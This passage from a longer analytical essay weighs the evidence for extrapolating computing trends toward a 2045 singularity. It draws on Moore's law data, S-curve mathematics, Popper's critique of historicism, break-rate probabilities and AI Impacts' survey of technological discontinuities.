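Both points are fair criticisms of the title, but they do little to weaken the result as evidence about forecasts. Bloom and colleagues themselves write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", and a forecaster who extends an exponential needs to know the answer to that question.

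The other criticism is that the factor of 18 is fragile. Guzey and colleagues start from the narrow estimate of 8. They halve it, assuming that chip firms now do more semiconductor research unrelated to density, divide it by four, assuming that the most talented people have left for software, and halve it again because old firms are slow. Research productivity is then twice as high as in 1971. This shows that the figure is uncertain, but every step after the first is a guess, and they themselves think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant.

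Kurzweil could answer that productivity falls within each paradigm and recovers when a new one begins. Bloom and colleagues looked for this in the whole US economy, where new industries should make up for those in which research productivity is falling. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. They measured output by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. This is a poor measure of invention. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The data on chips are therefore better evidence than the data on the whole economy, even though they cover a single paradigm.

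### A prophecy that engineers fulfilled

Money alone does not explain why the doubling was so regular. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law was just a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil quotes this explanation and rejects it. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* partly supports Isaac's view, calling the law in part a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry used it for long-term planning and to set research targets.

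A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, new materials and new design software, all made by different firms. Each firm wants to be ready at about the same time as the others, and a shared date makes that possible. From the early 1990s American chipmakers published a joint roadmap listing what each part of the industry had to achieve and by when, and it later became an international document. Firms that trusted the roadmap invested on its schedule, and their investment made the schedule come true.

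Coordination can make progress smoother, but it cannot produce a device that is impossible to build. It also cannot explain the exponential growth in the age of relays and vacuum tubes, when no industry plan existed. This supports Kurzweil's case. The risk for forecasters is that shared expectations can fail suddenly. If enough firms stop believing in the next target date, the others lose their reason to meet it.

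### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also funded a brain research institute, thought the forecasters had neglected software. In a 2011 article, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the singularity would not come by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. He considered all three unlikely by 2045 because science advances irregularly and because of what he called the "complexity brake". In the passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces, Allen and Greaves write that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more. In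 terms of the general formula, they were arguing that *p* is well below 1 for this kind of knowledge.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. His main reply was that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the instructions for growing it have to fit in the genome. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same few patterns a great many times.

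The genome's size limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. A few lines of code can generate patterns that nobody can predict without running the code, and much of what an adult brain contains is learned rather than encoded in the genome.

*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) offers a different reply, that nobody needs to understand the brain because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen had anticipated this argument. He thought a scan of the brain would show how its parts connect, but a working model would also require knowing how each part behaves. Cannon's general point has held up better than his example. Since 2011, engineers have built very capable AI by training large artificial neural networks on data, without first working out how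 the brain does the same things and with only a limited understanding of how the trained networks do them. This was the third of Allen's routes, and the brain's complexity did not block it.

As AI Impacts observes, Allen's argument also lacked any measure of how far brain science or AI had to go, or how fast either was moving. Without such measures, slow progress and a distant goal are not enough to conclude that the goal is out of reach by a particular year.

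### When machines do the research

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises a later stage of the forecast, in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people. He argues that anyone who predicts this is assuming very fast growth for a very long time, and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He expects growth to slow, partly because researchers find the easy ideas first. Most projects also contain some step that is hard to speed up. If AI made 90% of the work on a new chip instantaneous and left the rest at human pace, the project would go at most ten times as fast. Computing also needs energy and materials. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear improvement in performance. In chess, for example, programs have had to multiply their computing power again and again to keep gaining rating points at the same pace.

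David Chalmers, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, had already tried to answer an earlier version of the worry about diminishing returns in 2010. Chalmers thought that small differences in ability produce large differences in what people can design, and he compared the mathematician Alan Turing with an average person. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't measure either difference.

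The figures for Moore's law allow a rough estimate of how strong the feedback would have to be to keep growth exponential. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled 21 or 22 times and the research needed to maintain that pace rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If machines do the research, growth stays exponential when each doubling of density increases the amount of research they do by that same 14%. Growth speeds up if the increase is larger and slows down if it is smaller. This threshold is 10% with the narrow measure of research effort and 31% with the one for Intel and AMD.

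These thresholds are not high, since doubling a chip's density can nearly double the computing it does. So someone can accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still expect growth to speed up once machines do the research. But the estimate depends heavily on treating computing as a substitute for researchers, and Thorstad's bottlenecks are reasons to doubt that it is one. If people still have to build and test each new design, doubling the computing might increase the amount of research done by much less than 14%.

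### S-curves and their ceilings

Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, goes further than Allen or Thorstad. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he claims that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that every apparent one is the early part of an S-curve. He thinks Kurzweil makes the same mistake on logarithmic paper as people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper. According to Modis, the double exponential in Kurzweil's data appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price. Modis says both follow S-curves, and the ratio of two S-curves can speed up for a while and then slow down.

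The formula for an S-curve is

*x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the initial growth rate and *m* the date at which the curve is halfway up. Long before *m*, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential *E*(*t*) = *K*·e^(*r*(*t* − *m*)). Dividing one by the other gives

*x*/*E* = 1 − *x*/*K*.

The S-curve falls below its matching exponential by a percentage exactly equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below at 10% of the ceiling.

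This is why early data cannot fix the ceiling. The table shows an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every two years, with two S-curves that match it at the beginning:

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After twelve years the three curves are within about 6% of one another. Real price-performance data vary far more than that, since two computers on sale in the same year can easily differ by a factor of two. By year 40, however, the curve with the higher ceiling is about 500 times as high as the one with the lower ceiling. Signs of leveling off also appear late. A series at 10% of its ceiling will reach half its ceiling in only 3.2 of its original doubling times, or a little over six years in this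 example.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart rules out a ceiling just ahead. If the data are good enough to reveal a 20% shortfall from the exponential trend and there is none, the series is still below a fifth of its ceiling and can grow at least fivefold. That guarantees only a little more than two doublings, but the forecasts for 2045 need dozens.

Kurzweil accepts that his curves will level off in the end, as Modis acknowledges, and simply puts the ceiling very far away. Modis tried to locate it using what Kurzweil calls the "knee", the point at which an exponential seems to take off. World population stood at 28% of its eventual ceiling when its explosion began in about 1950, he reckoned, US oil production at about 10% and Moore's law at about 3%. He concluded that no more than a hundredfold increase ever follows a knee. If computing reaches its knee in 2045 with supercomputers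 at 6 × 10²³ operations a second, the ceiling must be below 10²⁵, where Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond. (A hundredfold increase would in fact allow 6 × 10²⁵, which hardly affects the comparison.)

This doesn't work because, as Modis points out, the apparent knee of an exponential depends on the vertical scale of the chart. His own examples also depend on when growth is taken to have begun. If the population explosion began in the seventeenth century, as some historians hold, the 28% becomes 8%. Even his best-documented ceiling looks doubtful. He had excellent data that already showed the curve bending, and he expected population to level off at 9 billion, but in 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

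Modis is right that exponential growth in the physical world must end, and forecasters are wrong to ignore this. But the principle cannot be used to predict when growth will end, and if a series has not visibly slowed, any date obtained by fitting an S-curve to it rests on an assumption. A useful estimate of the ceiling has to come from other evidence, such as the physics of the device or the size of the market.

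### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's case for acceleration also includes a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the internet. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line. In his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, the first stone tools and fire tens of thousands, and recent shifts in technology only a few years.

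Critics charge that the choice of milestones produces the curve. Suppose someone lists one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Every gap is then 90% of the time from the event to the present, and the chart shows a straight line. The line comes from picking the same number of events from each power of ten, not from the pace of history. People who know the recent past in more detail than the remote past will tend to pick events in roughly this way. An author who lists both the telephone and the World Wide Web, but treats the whole Cambrian explosion as one event, has already built much of the acceleration into the list.

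Kurzweil's defence was that fifteen independent lists show the same pattern. Modis, who supplied the data, disputes this. There were fourteen lists, and he had already warned that two were not independent. One had reached him without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil arrived at fifteen by counting the average of thirteen of the lists as another list. Even fully independent lists would not settle whether the pattern is real, because their authors can share a bias toward recent events.

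The chart also has a mathematical problem. If each gap between milestones is a fixed share of the time remaining until the present, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present, and the line implies infinitely many milestones by the day the chart is drawn. A similar chart drawn in 1900 would have put the climax in 1900. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made this sort of objection in "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is difficult to see past from outside, and does not mean a point of infinity. This clarifies his use of the word, but the chart gives no more reason to place a horizon in 2045 than to place an infinity there.

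Modis made a very different forecast from the same milestones. If the acceleration continued for a while, he expected the next milestone 13.4 years after the internet, which he dated to 1995, so it would come in 2008. On his S-curve it would take 38 years and come in 2033. Neither prediction can be shown to be wrong, because nobody has said what would count as a milestone.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

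Population offers a much better test of curve choice, because people can be counted. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula in the journal *Science* that fitted estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, a Friday, and the population becomes infinite. Von Foerster was not entirely serious about the date, but the fit was real. The curve is hyperbolic. Differentiating it gives the general growth formula with *p* slightly above 2, so the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to the number of people.

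Population might plausibly grow this way because more people have more ideas, better ideas lead to more food, and more food supports more people. This loop appears to have worked for most of history, although estimates of ancient populations are rough.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. The last column shows exponential growth from the actual 1960 population at 1.9% a year, the average rate of the 1950s.

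| Year | Von Foerster's formula | Actual population | Exponential at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 9.3 billion |

The formula was about 8% too low in 1960, 12% too high in 2000, and too high by a factor of 3.4 by 2020. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the formula's date in November 2026, and it gives no population for later dates. The exponential was far more accurate, although it was also too high by 2020 and its error was growing.

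Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and fewer than two and a half by 2020. As child mortality fell, and as schooling, incomes and access to contraception improved, parents chose smaller families. More ideas still produced more food, but this no longer led to more people. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper, and fell to about 1% by 2020, when the formula predicted 14%.

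This was a slope change, and it barely showed in the population figures for decades. In 1990, after thirty years, the formula was still within about 6% of the actual population. But it implied that population should be growing by 2.7% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.7% and falling. Anyone who checked only the population level would have kept trusting the curve more than twenty years after the mechanism behind it had failed.

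## The objection that past trends cannot rule out rare breaks

Von Foerster's formula fitted about two thousand years of population estimates, and the growth it described ended within a decade of its publication. Critics of the transhumanist forecasts think something similar could happen to computing. Different critics have supplied different parts of the case, which fit together into one argument:

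1. The predicted date is right only if computing keeps improving at about its past pace until it reaches the threshold.
2. That pace is a trend and not a law of nature, so it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.
3. Nobody can foresee every change in those conditions, because some of them depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
4. A long record without a break is weak evidence that no break will come before the predicted date.

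Therefore, the record of past growth does not justify confidence in the date.

Premise 1 holds for any date that a forecaster reads off a curve, but some forecasters base their dates on other evidence. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* rejects the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relies on surveys of AI experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these experts had absorbed the same arguments, so the trend shaped the survey results anyway. This is plausible but hard to show. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, which makes the sample unusual but does not show how the respondents formed their opinions.

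Fisher and Severini also separate a strong version of the forecast from a weak one. In 1983 Vinge treated the singularity as inevitable, although he thought nobody could yet predict the technical route to it. In 2009 Bostrom made a similar future conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being technically possible. He considered both conditions likely but not certain. If the other premises are even roughly right, the objection defeats the strong version. Against the weak version, it can only lower the probability that someone like Bostrom assigns to a date, by an amount that depends on how likely breaks are.

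### Trends and laws

The distinction in premise 2 comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows fixed laws toward a known end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a law is universal, while a trend describes one particular stretch of history. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's example of a thread that breaks under any weight above one pound. Anyone who knows this, and knows that a two-pound weight has been hung on the thread, can predict that it will break. The prediction has the form "if this happens, that will happen".

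Scientists can seldom predict unconditionally that something will happen. Astronomers can do so for eclipses because the solar system is isolated, repeats its motions and hardly changes. Human society has none of these features. Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about, but he insisted that each depends on conditions, which its believers tend to overlook. For example, Marx saw a trend toward the accumulation of means of production, but Popper remarked that nobody should expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He called the inability to imagine changes in a trend's conditions a "poverty of imagination".

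The American historian Henry Adams made this mistake. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the growth of coal mining. He later extended it to human thought and expected the curve of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. World coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that pace, output in 2020 would have been 4,096 times the 1900 level, but it was only about ten times as large. Coal output had grown so quickly while coal was replacing wood and water power in the industrialising countries, a shift that could happen only once.

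Kurzweil also proposes a "law of accelerating returns", which he applies to every evolutionary process. By Popper's standard, he is describing a single history, that of life and technology on Earth, and nobody can test the description on another one. But Kurzweil also explains the trend by feedback from better tools, growing spending and a supply of new methods, and Popper allowed that a trend with an explanation will last as long as its conditions do. Kurzweil could therefore make a forecast that Popper would accept by saying that $1,000 will buy a certain amount of computing by a certain year if spending keeps growing and new methods arrive on time. To give an unconditional date, he would have to say how likely those conditions are to hold.

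Popper's standard is too strict for much practical forecasting. Life insurers rely on trends in death rates, although a new disease or drug could change them, and they stay in business because the conditions behind those trends usually last. Premise 2 is true, but it establishes only that the trend in computing can end, not how likely it is to end before 2045.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

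Premise 3 comes from another of Popper's arguments. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's “Historicism”*, sets it out in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
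5. Therefore historicism fails.

Popper considered the second step nearly self-evident, because anyone who could work out today what a scientist will discover in ten years would already have made the discovery.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not know what later generations would learn about farming and birth control. Marx's forecast had a further problem. Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, it could affect the outcome, because publishing it told capitalists what threatened their system and gave them a chance to prevent it. Forecasts of computing have tended to help bring about what they predict. Chipmakers used Moore's law as a schedule, and Fisher and Severini suggest that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

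Popper conceded that his argument allows some social predictions, such as economists' forecasts of what will follow under stated conditions. It also allows forecasts of a field's pace that don't depend on knowing what the field will discover. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast for the chips of 1975 did not require him to know how engineers would make them. Kurzweil gives another good example, the project to sequence the human genome. When it began, critics calculated from the speed of existing methods that it would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Someone who extrapolated the improvement in sequencing would have come much closer than the critics, without knowing how the later machines would work.

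Popper's argument therefore does little to weaken a forecast of price-performance. It is a stronger objection to the step from cheap computing to a machine that thinks, since that step depends on what people discover as well as how fast they work. Even there, it shows only that the date is uncertain, because a discovery that nobody can predict may still come next year.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) makes the related complaint that forecasters extrapolate from an extrapolation when they extend Moore's law into the future and then assume that other fields will follow the same curve. In one of his examples, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone in 2002, and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts expected such systems to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann dismissed this as fantastic, because users had to concentrate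 intensely to send each bit and nobody knew enough about how specific thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

Both sides were partly wrong. The early figures imply that speed doubled about every 11 months. At that rate, the systems would have matched the pace of conversation, about 160 words a minute, by 2013. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported a brain implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute. At five letters to a word, that is 62 times the speed of 2006, so the doubling time since then had averaged nearly three years rather than 11 months. But the obstacle Nordmann described had not stopped progress. The researchers trained a neural network on the implant's signals without first working out a general theory of how the brain produces thoughts.

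### What sixty clean years prove

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, drew wide attention to the danger described in premise 4 with his book *The Black Swan* (2007). He imagines a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for a thousand days. Each meal adds to the turkey's evidence that people are kind, so it has the most evidence just before it is slaughtered for Thanksgiving. Taleb adds that the butcher, unlike the turkey, expects the slaughter.

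We can calculate how much evidence a record like the turkey's provides. If breaks happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* a year, the probability of going *n* years without one is e^(−*rn*). The table applies this formula to a record of 60 years, roughly the time since Moore published his observation, and to a forecast for the next 20, which extends just past 2045.

| Breaks per year | Chance of 60 years without a break | Chance of a break in the next 20 years |
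|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 2% |
| 1% | 55% | 18% |
| 2% | 30% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 86% |

Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis at 95% confidence if the data had less than a 5% chance of occurring under it. After 60 years without a break, the highest break rate that this test does not reject is the solution of e^(−60*r*) = 0.05, which is *r* = (ln 20)/60, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of a break in the next 20 years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

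This is an upper limit and should not be mistaken for an estimate. A rate of zero fits the record best, and a rate of 1% fits it quite comfortably. To get a single probability, a forecaster has to assume something about the rate before looking at the data. The rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every yearly probability of a break from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* years without a break, the probability of another *m* without one is

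(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* = 60 and *m* = 20, this is 61/81, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a break.

Both calculations assume that the break rate is constant, that what happens in one year does not affect the next, and that any break would have shown up in the data. Laplace's rule also starts from an odd assumption, a 50% chance of a break in the first year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more initial weight to low rates and leads to a probability of about 13%. A better starting point would be how often trends in other technologies have broken.

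A longer record lowers these estimates slowly. With 80 clean years, the upper limit for the next 20 falls from 63% to 53%, and Laplace's figure falls from 25% to 20%. It would take nearly 570 clean years to lower the upper limit to 10%.

There are also reasons to think a real trend's record is weaker evidence than the formulas imply. People choose to extrapolate trends that have already lasted a long time. If 100 trends each had a break rate of 5% a year, about five would last 60 years by luck, and these would be the famous ones. Each would still have a 63% chance of breaking in the next 20 years. Some breaks also go unnoticed for a long time, as the slowdown in population growth did, and nobody would survive to record the worst breaks. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, recalls how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war in October 1962, a near miss that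 does not show up on a chart of computing speed.

The past record may itself contain breaks. In Kurzweil's data, the doubling time fell from three years to two and then to about one. He considers this a smooth acceleration, but someone who expected a straight line on a logarithmic chart could count the two increases in slope over about 90 years as breaks.

Adams's coal series covered exactly 60 years when he wrote about it. If output had kept doubling every decade, it would have quadrupled by 1920, but it had not even doubled. This is a single case, and it is memorable because the forecast failed, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

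Premise 4 is therefore correct about the record alone, which is compatible with any chance of a break from negligible to well above half. But a forecaster, unlike the turkey, may have other evidence. Someone who has seen working prototypes of the next two generations of chips has good reason to expect a few more years of progress, whatever Laplace's rule implies. Someone who knows that transistors are approaching the size of atoms has reason to expect trouble that does not show in the record.

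### Wars, averages and new methods

Kurzweil often points out that computing kept improving through two world wars and the Great Depression. This is good evidence that the trend can withstand some kinds of large upheaval, but not all. His series of 49 machines averages about one every two years, so a pause of several years could easily escape notice. The Second World War also helped computing. The British government paid for codebreaking machines, and the US Army commissioned ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. A war that destroyed chip factories would test the trend very differently, especially now that a single company in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

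Another reply is that price-performance averages over the failures of particular firms and designs. Kurzweil finds it remarkable that a chaotic process of innovation and competition produces such smooth curves. Averaging can explain this, but it only smooths out independent failures, not those that affect every firm at once. Suppose ten firms pursue separate designs, each with a 30% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all ten will fail in the same year only about once in 170,000 years. But if there is also a 1% chance each year of something that stops every firm, all of them will stop about once a century, however many firms there are.

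It also does not protect the other, narrower trends that Kurzweil's forecast depends on, such as the yearly doubling he expected in the resolution of brain scans. The science writer Adam Becker reports in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the best noninvasive scans of living brains in 2024 were not noticeably sharper than those of 2000. Yearly doubling would have improved their resolution by a factor of nearly 17 million. Computing became much cheaper over the same years, but that did not sustain the trend in scanning.

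Nordmann questions whether progress overall has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. He was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen less change. His list of inventions has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart of milestones, since the author decides what goes on it. Child mortality is a better measure, but it does not clearly support him, because in the United States it has fallen by nearly another 80% since 1960. The later fall represents many fewer children's lives, but the percentage improvement has not slowed.

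Kurzweil's main reply is that new methods replace exhausted ones, as they have four times in computing. Laplace's rule, applied to these transitions instead of years, gives one chance in six that the next one will fail. Becker objects that nothing guarantees a replacement will arrive on schedule, and he cites travel speed as a case in which none did. For thousands of years, nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse, at about 35 miles an hour. Steam trains matched that speed by 1830, and then cars, aeroplanes and rockets each raised the record, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour in May 1969.

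That is a 700-fold increase in 139 years, or a doubling about every 15 years, although the growth was uneven. If it had continued, people would have been travelling at around 350,000 miles an hour by 2025. When Becker wrote, he knew of no crew that had gone faster than Apollo 10. Going much faster takes enormous resources, and nobody has found a fifth method that would need far fewer, even though four had already followed one another.

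Kurzweil's prediction about the next method in computing has had mixed results. In 2001 he considered it obvious that circuits would become three-dimensional, and he favoured building them from carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. Chipmakers now stack transistors and whole chips, as Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told Becker, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Liu does not expect the number of transistors in a given volume to keep growing exponentially. She also thinks Kurzweil's law leaves out the growing complexity that comes with each advance.

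Finally, defenders of extrapolation can say that the possibility of a break does not yield a better date. This is true, and a planner who has to choose a year will learn more from the trend than from a warning that it could break. People who reject the trend also often rely on another extrapolation without admitting it. But the critics are disputing how much confidence the date deserves, so they do not need to offer another one. If a forecaster is 90% sure of being roughly right when no break occurs, and there is a 25% chance of a break that would make the date wrong, the overall confidence should be about 68%.

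### Earlier as well as later

Under the four premises, a break could speed up progress as well as delay it. Taleb counted the computer, the internet and the laser among the great surprises of the past, and inventions like these can make other technologies arrive sooner. A critic who argues that trends break, so human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, is as overconfident as the forecaster.

Modis usually expects growth to reach a ceiling, and his forecast of internet use shows how a sceptic can set that ceiling too low. Fisher and Severini report that he fitted an S-curve to the figures for the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Modis had called the figure tentative and warned that new data could change the curve.

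Allowing for breaks in both directions can leave the central forecast almost unchanged while making it much less certain. Take the earlier example, in which a series with a two-year doubling time reaches its threshold in year 40. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a slope change in year 10, which is equally likely to halve the doubling time or to double it. The series then has a 12.5% chance of reaching the threshold in year 25, a 75% chance in year 40, and a 12.5% chance in year 70. The average is just under year 42, but the original date has a 25% chance of being wrong by at least fifteen years. The average is later than the original date because a slowdown adds more years than an equal acceleration removes.

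### Vinge's wall and Kurzweil's curve

Transhumanists disagree about whether the singularity would be a break. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts superintelligence and acceleration but not discontinuity. He sees no reason to consider the step to superintelligence more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

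The discontinuity was essential to Vinge's idea of the singularity. In a passage from his 1993 essay that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* reproduces, he described the change as "a throwing away of all the previous rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem early, because their most careful extrapolations led to an "opaque wall across the future". According to Becker, when people pressed Vinge to describe what lay beyond this change, he usually answered by asking why they thought he had called it the singularity.

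Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* traces Vinge's metaphor to mathematics, while Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, traces it to black holes. The difference affects what would count as a singularity. An infinite growth rate would be a property of the curve, but the boundary around a black hole limits what people outside it can know, and such a limit could exist even if every curve stayed smooth.

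In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil defines the singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but he later writes that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture". He reconciles the two statements by distinguishing the curve from how people experience it. During the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public did not notice. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and people thought it had come from nowhere. He argues that the singularity will likewise look like a break to people with today's brains, although growth will remain finite throughout. He also believes that people can already make meaningful statements about life after it.

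Kurzweil claims that the twentieth century's progress amounts to 20 years at the rate of 2000. He expected the next block of that much progress to take 14 years and the one after that to take seven. Bess keeps halving the time and finds that after about 27 years, a block would take only eight hours. He rightly calls this absurd, but halving the time for each block assumes hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth, with the rate of progress doubling every ten years, the blocks shorten much more gradually. The fifteenth takes about 11 months and ends in 2044.

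A smooth exponential curve has a drawback for Kurzweil, though, because nothing on it marks the singularity, as *The Singularity is Nonsense* points out. Yet Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book, quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*, that "we are finally getting to the steep part" of a fifty-year-old exponential trend. Where the steep part appears depends on the scale of the chart, as does the knee that Modis looked for.

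Vinge's account also creates a problem for the sixteen years between Kurzweil's two main dates. Vinge expected progress to become much faster once machines more intelligent than people were driving it. If the human-level AI that Kurzweil predicts for 2029 doubled the speed of progress in computing, the level he expects in 2045 would arrive in 2037. A tenfold increase would bring it forward to 2030. To keep the date of 2045, Kurzweil has to assume that his curve already allows for machines doing the research. He fitted it to computers that human engineers designed, so he cannot tell from the data whether it does. He could argue that factories and experiments would hold the machines back, but his critics cite the same sort of bottleneck when they predict a slowdown.

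Someone who accepts Vinge's view can still extrapolate as far as the arrival of superhuman machines, as Vinge did. But they cannot use the earlier trend to date anything Kurzweil places after that, such as the merger of brains with the cloud or the copying of minds.

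## How often technology trends have jumped or broken

Computing's record is weak evidence of how likely a break is, so a forecaster needs to know how often trends in other technologies have broken. To estimate this base rate, some researchers have searched history for jumps and counted them. Others have run hindcasts, forecasting past costs from earlier data alone and then checking how far off the forecasts were.

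### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts (2015) carried out the most thorough search for jumps and kept revising it until 2021. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, which they gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for images of graphs with sudden rises. They then had to decide what to measure. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a 1793 machine that removes the seeds from cotton, the measure could be the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. The researchers chose measures that people would care about, that seemed likely to contain a jump, and for which they could find data. They ended up with 38 trends and had still not finished with about fifty of the suggestions.

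They give the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later a new machine takes it to 800. Those 200 units are worth 100 years at the old rate and took only five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. For a quantity that grows exponentially with doubling time *T*, the same rule gives

jump in years = *T* · log₂(*x*_new/*x*_old) − years elapsed.

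AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity if it equals more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one if it equals more than 100 years. Some trends were so erratic or badly recorded that a point far from the line was not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it was.

Measured this way, a given improvement counts for much more in a slow trend than in a fast one. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a tenfold jump equals about 231 years of progress. If it doubles every two years, as computing has for long periods, the same jump equals only 6.6 years and does not count as a discontinuity. Price-performance would have to jump 32-fold to count as one, and about a quadrillion-fold (2⁵⁰) to count as a large one. So a low rate of large discontinuities in other technologies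 would not rule out jumps in computing that most people would consider enormous.

### Ten events

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, but far fewer that were both large and robust:

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the 14 in the last column to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The pyramid counts three times because it broke height records under three different definitions.

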